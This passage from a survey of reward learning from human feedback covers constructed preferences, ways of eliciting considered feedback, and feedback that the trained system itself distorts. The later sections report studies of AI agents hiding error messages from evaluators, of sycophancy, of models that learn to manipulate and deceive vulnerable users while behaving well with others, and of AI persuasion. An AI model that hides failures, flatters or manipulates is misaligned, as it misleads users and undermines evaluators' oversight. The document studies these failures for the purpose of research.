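Asking people what they want can partly create the answer, as Kanwal and Tran concluded. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence of this in the 1970s with pairs of gambles, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but demanded a higher price for the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

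Infante and colleagues describe another experiment, in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong.

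Asking people about their happiness does not avoid the problem, because when they judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

If people construct their preferences, ideal conditions would be one more setting in which to construct them, not a way to uncover an existing answer. Infante and colleagues find this tension in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend "nudging" people towards better choices. Sunstein and Thaler argue that a cafeteria can't simply give customers what they want, because customers whose choices depend on how the food is displayed lack well-formed preferences. But they also want to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement, which requires a judgement that doesn't depend on the display.

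Constructed preferences are not arbitrary, though. If one student's values covered the whole range between the two medians, they would keep the mug when offered $2 and give it up for $10 under either wording. Their choice would depend on the wording only at prices between the medians. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose to respect the choices that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change and to accept the remaining ambiguity. Infante and colleagues call this criterion "rather unhelpful". It would leave the article and the clip unranked, but it would settle many less finely balanced choices.

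### How far away the ideal is

Carroll and colleagues call an ideal state of mind even less attainable than a correct human model, by which they mean that it is harder to reach. Two separate claims are that nobody could simulate such a state and that there is no single ideal state.

Nobody can reach complete idealisation, but most questions don't require it. Fred only has to look in the boxes, which is far easier than building an accurate model of how he guesses. For narrow questions like his, Carroll and colleagues rank the two routes in the wrong order.

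A less than ideal state can also be good enough when the learner only needs low regret, since the article still ranks above the clip as long as the clip's evening bonus is below 1. But a partial improvement in the person's state can make their ranking worse. Someone who overrated both the article and the clip by 2 would rank them correctly, and correcting only the article's rating would reverse the order.

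Simulation, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind, would avoid having to change the person. The AI would need a model of how the person's answers depend on their knowledge, feelings and experiences, and it would have to rely on that model in states nobody has observed. This is a harder version of the modelling route. A learner that could already separate a person's wants from their errors would have the true reward without simulating an ideal conversation. Simulating small changes to the person is more promising, because one can check a prediction about what Fred would say after seeing the diamond by showing it to him, whereas one cannot check what he would say after living another hundred years.

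The lack of a single ideal state is the most serious of the three problems because better technology would not help solve it. It does not arise in every case. With full information, natural Bob and influenced Bob would probably agree about conspiracy theories, since most of them are false. But Fernando's working self and his retired self may both know all the facts and still disagree about his pension.

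Yudkowsky anticipates such cases. He calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways, and "muddle" when they contradict each other, such as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. If there is too much of either, his AI should leave the question open instead of guessing. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all, but not to fill our lives with it.

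This caution suits irreversible decisions, but it favors Fernando's retired self. An AI that kept his options open would decline the irrevocable donation, leaving the decision to that later self, who prefers to give the money to his children.

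## Practical ways to get more considered feedback

Designers can't put people into an ideal state of mind, but they can make smaller changes, such as letting people inspect the options before choosing. Researchers have reworded questions, trained the people who answer them, made people wait before choosing, shown them the consequences, and let them change their answers.

Most of these changes aim to make feedback more consistent, which helps a learner because its model of the human then fits better. But a method brings feedback closer to the true reward only if it removes a cause of error, and feedback can fit the model much better even if the cause remains. For example, an app could get perfectly consistent answers by telling people always to pick the item with the shorter title.

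### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit a preference model better by changing how people turn their reward functions into answers, without changing the reward functions themselves. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid, where each move scored −1, each coin +1 and reaching the destination +50.

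The usual model of how people make such comparisons assumes that they add up the rewards along each route. A rival model assumes that people judge the decisions, which in this task means comparing the highest total the van could still reach. Suppose the van starts 10 moves from its destination. On route A it moves twice towards the destination, and on route B it moves twice away from it and collects a coin each time.

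| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the route | −2 | 0 |
| Most the van can earn afterwards | 42 | 38 |
| Highest total it can still reach | 40 | 38 |

Someone who adds up the rewards will prefer B, while someone who judges the decisions will prefer A. If a person chose A, a learner that assumed they were adding up the rewards would misinterpret the choice, and might infer that they dislike coins.

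The researchers tried three ways to encourage people to follow each rule. They displayed the relevant numbers beside the routes, taught people to work the numbers out, or changed only the question. When they changed the question, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the adding rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the decision rule. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in a comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

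| What the researchers changed | People per group | Adding rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Trained people | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Trained people, then gave them a different task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but a designer can only do this if they already know the person's reward function. Training people on one task and then collecting feedback on another is more realistic, but it moved people only towards the adding rule. The researchers suspect that the decision rule was too tiring to calculate, since people trained in it found it harder to concentrate. Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but it had the weakest effect, and its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the task with random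 events, a question meant to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards the decision rule instead.

On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in the adding rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while people trained in the decision rule rated theirs at 6.3. Training in the adding rule made answers fit the most common human model much better, although the people giving those answers only half agreed with the rule. The rewards inferred from their answers also led to near-optimal behaviour less often than those inferred from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity that the adding rule leaves in the reward.

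These experiments don't test whether answers came closer to what people want, because the researchers had told everyone what each move, coin and delivery was worth. The adding rule could do harm in the choice between the article and the clip. Someone who learned to count only the enjoyment of the evening itself would pick the clip more reliably, which would make the learner more confident of the wrong answer. Asking which choice would be the better decision seems more promising, but nobody in these experiments faced a temptation. The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since the adding rule can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it while the decision rule shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

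A designer can also ask for a different kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that a bias may affect one kind but not another. Someone who misjudges the effects of their actions gives poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished routes because they don't have to predict anything. The people who crashed in Lunar Lander because they didn't allow enough for gravity could presumably have said which of two recorded flights was better. In a case like that, switching to comparisons removes the cause of the error.

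Ghosal and colleagues argue for this possibility but do not test it. The only bias they simulated in comparisons was short-sightedness, and it still affected the comparisons. Even a learner that knew the exact form of the bias could recover the reward well only over a narrow range of discount factors. So comparisons may help people who plan or steer badly, but there is no reason to expect them to help people who are tempted.

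Their experiments concern a simpler remedy, which is to measure how reliable each kind of feedback is. They add a number β to the Boltzmann model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and higher values mean fewer mistakes. Researchers measure β by giving people a reward function to follow and seeing how closely they follow it. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 62% of the time when the rewards are known to differ by 1. Their β is about 0.5. If they later pick one option over another 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 2.

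In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give. Measuring β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. This choice matters because, in simulations, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons about people who made few mistakes but less about people who made many.

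Measuring β can help with some systematic biases. For simulated people who were short-sighted and also drawn to the largest single reward, a learner with a default β lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. With a measured β it lost 11%, and with an exact model of both biases it lost 5%. For overoptimistic people, measuring β made little difference. A measured β changes how much the learner trusts the answers, but it doesn't correct the direction of a bias. If a person picks the clip over the article on 73% of evenings, the learner will infer a higher reward for the clip at any positive β.

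### Drawing attention to what people overlook

People make some errors because they can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations don't show whether the person is indifferent to the distance or wasn't paying attention to it.

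One program compares how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations, both when the robot controls that feature and when it ignores it. A language model filters out features irrelevant to the task. The program then names the feature it is uncertain about and prompts the person for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people who received these explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who got no guidance or only watched the robot.

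The same researchers later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, as Merker, Walker and Bobu describe in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Their human model allows for attention:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢdᵢ))

Here wᵢ is how much feature i matters to the person, dᵢ is how much more of it A has than B, and βᵢ is how much the person attends to it. When the program prompts people to focus on the laptop, it sets βᵢ to zero for every other feature.

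Suppose movement A keeps the cup one unit further from the laptop than movement B but one unit less upright, and the person gives distance a weight of 1 and uprightness a weight of 2. If β is 1 for both features, the person picks A 27% of the time when weighing both. If they consider only the laptop, as instructed, they pick A 73% of the time, and the program correctly infers a weight of 1 for distance. But if they still weigh both features, the program infers a weight of −1, as though they wanted the coffee near the laptop.

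The researchers told twelve people what the robot should aim for, then had them try the method. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks, with and without explanations. The researchers also varied whether the program kept what it had inferred about the neglected feature from the earlier demonstrations.

Explanations and discarding both improved the inferred reward, and each had a larger effect when combined with the other. Both effects were very large, with a partial η² (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.87 for explanations and 0.92 for discarding. People found the questions easier with an explanation, but they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't clearly prefer getting explanations.

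Most people would admit that forgetting the laptop was a mistake, and a reminder corrects it. But a reminder also narrows the question to the feature it names. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse because the answers carried no information about how to balance the laptop against everything else. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. If an app asked whether a person was more likely to remember the article or the clip next week, they would probably choose the article, but their answer wouldn't show how much being memorable should count against being relaxing. The person who wrote the question also chose to mention being memorable rather than being relaxing.

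Training can teach people to look further ahead without being reminded. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues had people plan three-step routes with hidden gains and losses, which they could reveal for $1 each. Amounts went up to $4 in the first step, $8 in the second and $48 in the third, so people who looked only at the first step did badly. When someone revealed an unhelpful amount, the tutor made them wait and highlighted a better place to look.

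Each group had about 50 people. The share who looked only at immediate payoffs fell from 45% to zero with the tutor, and from 38% to 9% among people who practised alone. Tutored people then earned $36.20 a round, against $24.60 for the others. They also did better on a longer task with a different story, earning $37.40 against $27.40. In another experiment, people who had practised with the tutor earned $38.00 a round the next day, while people who had only read the advice earned $24.20. Watching a video of the best strategy worked as well as practice.

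The tutor clearly removes one error, not looking at later payoffs, but that error is easy to identify when every payoff is in dollars. Someone who has looked at the later payoffs and still wants the clip may not be making this error. Lieder and colleagues leave open whether the training improves everyday decisions, which they say future work should test.

### Changing the time

People may also overlook consequences because they haven't had time to think. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) recruited 122 people online to complete tasks over two one-hour periods for $20. Each person decided how many tasks to do in each hour, and postponing tasks to the second hour usually meant doing more in total.

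One group chose when to do a set of tasks as soon as they heard the terms. Another heard the same terms, waited an hour and then chose. Waiting increased the number of tasks people put in the first hour by 17%, or half a standard deviation. It also raised the share of choices that put every task in the first hour from 46% to 73%. A third group waited an hour before hearing the terms, and they chose much like the first group. So the chance to think about this particular choice seems to have made the difference.

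In a laboratory version, where people could not talk to anyone while they waited, the increase was 14%. Waiting did not improve their scores on a surprise test of careful reasoning, which suggests that it didn't make them more careful in general.

Another group chose as soon as they heard the terms, but for two work periods that began an hour later. This resembles the elicitation route, where the app's morning survey asks about the evening. Choosing ahead had only 40% of the effect of waiting. The people who waited chose just before the work began, so they were still tempted to postpone it. Time to think apparently mattered more than distance from the temptation, which fits Enke and colleagues' finding that much apparent impatience comes from the difficulty of the calculation. The app might therefore do better to announce the article and the clip at noon and ask in the evening, or at least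 to leave some time between announcing the options and asking about them.

Waiting led people to do less work for the same pay, which few would call a worse choice. It is harder to tell whether waiting improved choices in Imas and colleagues' field experiment at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, and its value rose by one bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags. When they had to wait a day before using the coupon, the share who redeemed it at the first opportunity fell from 25% to 9%. But someone who has run out of flour isn't making a mistake by redeeming the coupon at once, and a day's wait might give them time to get flour elsewhere. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out other explanations for the field result.

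These results show that people choose differently after thinking, but not which choice they stand by. Offering to bind people to an earlier answer would be a weak test, because even those who know their own weaknesses may decline, as Ericson and Laibson warned. The group that chose an hour ahead can't settle this either, because they weren't given the option of deciding later.

A designer can also wait to collect feedback until the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that an evaluator who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that the prediction depends on what the assistant said. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. They buy nothing if the assistant is honest (a utility of 0), but buy an unsuitable television if it is dishonest (a utility of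 −1). At the end of the conversation, however, the deceived customer expects to be happy with the television, so the dishonest assistant may get the higher rating.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulates what the customer does next and whether the purchase meets their needs. The evaluator then rates the conversation in light of that outcome. The simulated outcome must not depend on the assistant's claims about the product, or it could repeat any that are false.

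Liang and colleagues trained assistants on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a language model standing in for the human evaluators. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two assistants. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

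| | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so a developer who collected only the first rating would not have known that one of them was misleading people. Here hindsight corrects a clear error, a false belief about what one is buying. The training feedback came from a language model, so the study doesn't establish how well human evaluators would do with simulated outcomes. But people lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant by more than a point once they knew the real outcomes.

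Hindsight is less trustworthy when the consequence is an experience rather than a fact about a product. The morning after watching clips, a person may be tired and no longer enjoying them, so they could undervalue the pleasure as much as they overvalued it the night before. They may also judge by values that the experience has changed, as influenced Bob would.

### Letting people correct themselves

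In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the goal so that they could tell whether an answer was right. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead let people follow their own preferences and decide which of their answers were mistakes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked about 110 people to consider general rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C must also choose A over C. Accepting a rule meant letting a computer apply it for them in choices that could count for real money. People accepted the six main rules about 85% of the time, and the online appendix reports that 60% accepted all six. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example, which people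 accepted only about 10% of the time.

Participants then made choices that could break the rules, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Each person next saw the rules they had accepted beside the choices that broke them. For each conflict, they could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or keep both as they were. People changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

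When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually changed the choices, as Savage did with his answers to Allais's puzzle. But earlier, in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people kept breaking such rules even after reading arguments for them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have examined the question since 2010, and that the methods all involve some "education" or "preaching".

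Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced this pressure by making it as easy to drop the rule as to change the choice, but they may not have eliminated it. In a shorter online experiment, people with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to match the rule. They may have made more careless mistakes in their original choices, or been more willing to go along with a rule they were shown.

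Correcting an inconsistency also doesn't guarantee that the new answers are true. Suppose someone prefers the article to a podcast, the podcast to the clip, and the clip to the article. If they reverse the last answer, the article comes first and the clip last. If they reverse the first instead, the podcast comes first and the article last. Both sets of answers are transitive and would suit the Bradley-Terry model, but at most one can match the person's true reward.

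The advantage of letting people revise their answers is that they, not the designer, decide which ones to reverse. The designer still has to assume that the revised answer is better than the original. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this assumption by arguing that people know more when they revise, because they can see the rule and their choices together. That seems reasonable for lotteries, whose odds and payoffs don't depend on when a person chooses.

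An app could show people their morning and evening answers together and ask whether either was a mistake. People might reject whichever answer they gave at the other time of day, so the app should ask in both the morning and the evening. If they stood by the same answer both times, that would be good evidence for it. If they stood by whichever answer matched the time of day, more careful questions would probably not resolve the disagreement.

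## Feedback influenced by the system being trained

A system that learns from people's feedback can also change what they notice, believe and want. For example, an app that asks people to review their own answers still decides what they see between questions. Both routes to the true reward, modeling the errors in people's feedback and reducing them, leave out this influence because they treat the errors as otherwise fixed.

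A system can undo a correction just by choosing what to show. Suppose every video clip has a true reward of 0, but evening feedback adds a bonus of 0 to half the clips and 4 to the other half. A learner that subtracts the average bonus of 2 from every clip will rate the first half at −2 and the second half at 2. It still rates the article at its true reward of 1, so the system will show a clip from the second half every evening. The human model is right about the average clip, but the system selects the clips whose bonus that model underestimates.

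The worst-case theorems about misspecification are harder to dismiss when the system being trained influences the feedback. Hong and colleagues doubted that a real person's bias would fall on exactly the actions that appear in the data. But training can produce that match without coincidence, because the system tries many actions and repeats those that get the best feedback, including any rated highly by mistake.

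A system can also earn better feedback by changing the person, as when conspiracy theories make Bob want more of them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant rewarded for her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well.

Collecting all the feedback before the system acts would prevent the system from influencing it, but the learned reward could then go out of date. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a user approved of at the start. A fixed reward model is also unreliable for behaviour that nobody has rated, which is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did.

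### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A system can distort feedback without changing what anyone wants. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and colleagues, analyses evaluators who see only part of what a system did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. What they see has an apparent value, which is an average over everything that might have happened:

apparent value = Σ (belief that it happened) × (true value if it did)

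The evaluators choose between options as the Boltzmann model predicts, but based on the options' apparent values. A learner that assumes the evaluators saw everything will infer these apparent values instead of the true ones, and training will then make the system look as good as possible.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluators see. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure that appears in the log −2, a hidden failure −3, and not trying 0. The agent should try the installation and report any errors, which is worth 1 on average, while hiding them is worth 0.5. But if the software doesn't appear in the log, evaluators can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value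 this log at −0.3. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 1.85 on average, so the agent learns from training to hide them.

The evaluators' 10% estimate of the chance of a hidden failure may have been accurate when training began. But once the agent hides every error, every silent log conceals a failure, and evaluators who still rely on the old estimate keep rewarding the agent for hiding errors. They would rate reporting errors more highly only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds. Evaluators who reasoned perfectly and always knew exactly how the agent behaves would not overrate the agent on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

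They call this failure deceptive inflation. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system gives up true reward to stop evaluators from underrating it. They compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the evaluators, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what evaluators see.

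### What a model of their beliefs can recover

Modelling the evaluators' beliefs offers a partial remedy. If those beliefs are known, a learning algorithm can search for true values that explain the evaluators' choices, given what they thought had happened. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every course of events, up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to these totals that would average to zero under the evaluators' beliefs, whatever they observed.

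In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose evaluators who see a success think there is a 10% chance that the messages were off. Adding 9 to the value of success with messages off and subtracting 1 from the value of success with messages on leaves the evaluators' average value for a success at 4, so they would make the same choices. Under these altered values, hiding errors is worth 5 on average and reporting them only 0.5. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluators could still infer the altered values and teach the agent to hide errors.

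The ambiguity disappears in Lang and colleagues' second example, where a successful installation produces no log message. The evaluators' choices then contain enough information to recover the total rewards. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. In four tests with simulated evaluators, a learner that assumed the evaluators had full information never found the best behaviour. A learner that was given the evaluators' beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

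This is encouraging for narrow tasks in which a developer can find out what evaluators believe. But the theorems assume each evaluator's beliefs and reward function stay the same, and evaluators who discover one hidden failure will interpret the next silent log differently. The developer would have to keep measuring evaluators' beliefs as the system changed. It is often simpler to show evaluators more, as hindsight feedback does by revealing the outcome. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which evaluators see everything.

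### Flattery

An answer can also look good because it agrees with the person rating it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants, and found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Preference data became the usual explanation for sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

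Sycophancy was still common in 2026. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models took the user's side in 51% of cases where members of an online forum had judged the user to be wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. The same answer can therefore earn a better rating and make the person surer that they were right, which may lead them to rate agreement even more highly next time.

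Preference data now looks less important as a source of sycophancy than it did in 2023. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Models that had learned only from general text and example answers were, on average, about as sycophantic as the finished ones. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

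Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who gave the feedback and how. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots, but −2.3 points in a collection from five countries that aimed to capture diverse values. This suggests that better elicitation can reduce the reward for flattery.

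Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect when a model had information about the user. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. This complicates reward learning, because a system needs to know something about a person to learn what that particular person wants.

All these figures depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

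Neither study of preference data covers a system that keeps learning from its users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained such systems, using language models and feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Further safety training and filtering by a language model helped in some settings but backfired in others.

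The experiment shows that a human model that is right about 98% of users may not be good enough, since training can teach a system to exploit the other 2%. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people are vulnerable.

### How much AI changes people's views

Flattery appeals to views a person already holds, but a sufficiently persuasive system might also get better feedback by changing those views. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds about British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

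The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems can supply. When the researchers limited the systems to human writing speeds and message lengths, the systems did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Evaluators who rely on a system's own account of its work would probably have the same difficulty recognizing false claims.

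Warning people about an AI system's bias might not stop it from influencing them. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which 2,500 people wrote about social issues with the help of a biased AI system. Their views moved towards the system's position, even when the researchers had told them about the bias.

Persuasion is much weaker when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point compared with an ordinary chatbot. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation,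 which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Their AI fundraiser had raised more than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that chatbots could substantially increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory, which makes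 Bob's case less far-fetched. Later corrections reversed the increase.

Even a short-lived effect can distort a learned reward, because people often rate an answer immediately, when its influence is strongest. There is much less evidence that AI has lasting effects on what people want. These experiments measured opinions, beliefs and small donations, and someone can change their mind about a tax while still wanting the same things in life.

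The experiments don't rule out lasting changes either. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when one topic came up, and the researchers had told it what to argue. A system that learned from each person's reactions could discover which topics and methods worked. People also ask assistants for advice about their jobs and marriages, and such open advice is closer to the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. But advice doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how people split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity.

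A person's view can change without being distorted. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant that told Fred which box held the diamond would change his answer and bring it closer to what he wants. A learner that saw only the change in his answer could not tell whether the assistant had informed or misled him.

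If the effects of persuasion fade, a designer could reduce them by waiting before asking for feedback. That might work for an assistant that someone consults once about a purchase, but it would help less with one they talk to every day, because each conversation could renew the influence before it wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make it grow.

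## What can be recovered when neither condition fully holds

An assistant that someone talks to every day will have an imperfect model of that person, and it will have influenced some of the feedback it learns from. If the model is only slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward may still be small, according to Hong and colleagues' bound. Otherwise, a designer can look for conclusions that hold regardless of which answers were mistakes, instead of trying to recover the whole reward function.

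### Rankings that no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This must hold regardless of circumstances such as the time of day, the order of the options or which one is the default.

Suppose an app can show an article, a podcast, a video clip or an advertisement. In the morning a person prefers them in that order. In the evening they put the clip first, followed by the article, the podcast and the advertisement. The rule ranks the article above the podcast, and all three above the advertisement. It doesn't rank the clip against the article or the podcast. This settles four of the six comparisons, and the app can at least stop showing advertisements.

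The rule never contradicts a person's choices, because it never ranks another option in a set above one they would pick from that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options. Their ranking can leave some pairs unranked, but it never contains cycles. For example, when offered two options at a time, someone might pick a over b, b over c and c over a, but choose a when all three are available. The rule ranks a above b and b above c, and leaves a and c unranked. It uses the choices themselves as guidance, so it doesn't depend on the idea of a rational inner agent, which Infante and colleagues criticised.

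Bernheim and Rangel argue against removing the conflict by treating "the article, chosen in the morning" and "the article, chosen in the evening" as different options, because this would make the person's choices useless to anyone deciding for them. The app would be choosing between "the article, chosen by the app" and "the clip, chosen by the app", and the person has never chosen between those.

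The rule has to change when feedback is noisy. Under the Boltzmann model, people occasionally pick even a much worse option, so a rule that requires one option never to be chosen over another would rank nothing. A learner could instead rank one option above another if its inferred reward is higher in every circumstance. The article's reward is 1 higher than the clip's in the morning and 1 lower in the evening, so the two would stay unranked. An option whose reward was 4 higher than the clip's in the morning would still be 2 higher in the evening, so it would rank above the clip.

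The rule also settles less when consequences are far away. Take someone with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a β of 0.95 and a δ close to 1, measured in days. They value a benefit of 100 in 30 days at about 95 today. But Bernheim and Rangel prove that the benefit ranks above an immediate pleasure only if it is still worth more after applying β once for every day of delay:

0.95³⁰ × 100 ≈ 21

The benefit therefore ranks above pleasures worth less than 21 and below those worth more than 95, but is not ranked against those in between. The range is so wide because someone who expects to give in to temptation later may take the pleasure now. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

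### Discarding suspect choices

A designer can settle more comparisons by ignoring the choices made in some circumstances. Dropping the evening choices gives the app a complete ranking with the article at the top, and dropping the morning choices gives it one with the clip at the top. Bernheim and Rangel, too, say that choices alone cannot decide between the two rankings.

Asking the person which of their choices should count doesn't resolve this, because they have to answer at a particular time. An answer given before the evening is one more choice made in advance. To give it priority, the designer would have to assume that such answers outrank ordinary choices, or ask which answers count, and so on without end.

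Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. On this view, a mistake is a choice that was made under a misunderstanding and contradicts the person's other choices. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would conclude that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of a misunderstanding could come from a test of what the person knew, or from their admission that they had missed something.

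This still requires a normative assumption, but a mild one that most people would accept. It would correct Fred's choice of the wrong box, but it doesn't help with the article and the clip if the person fully understands both in the evening.

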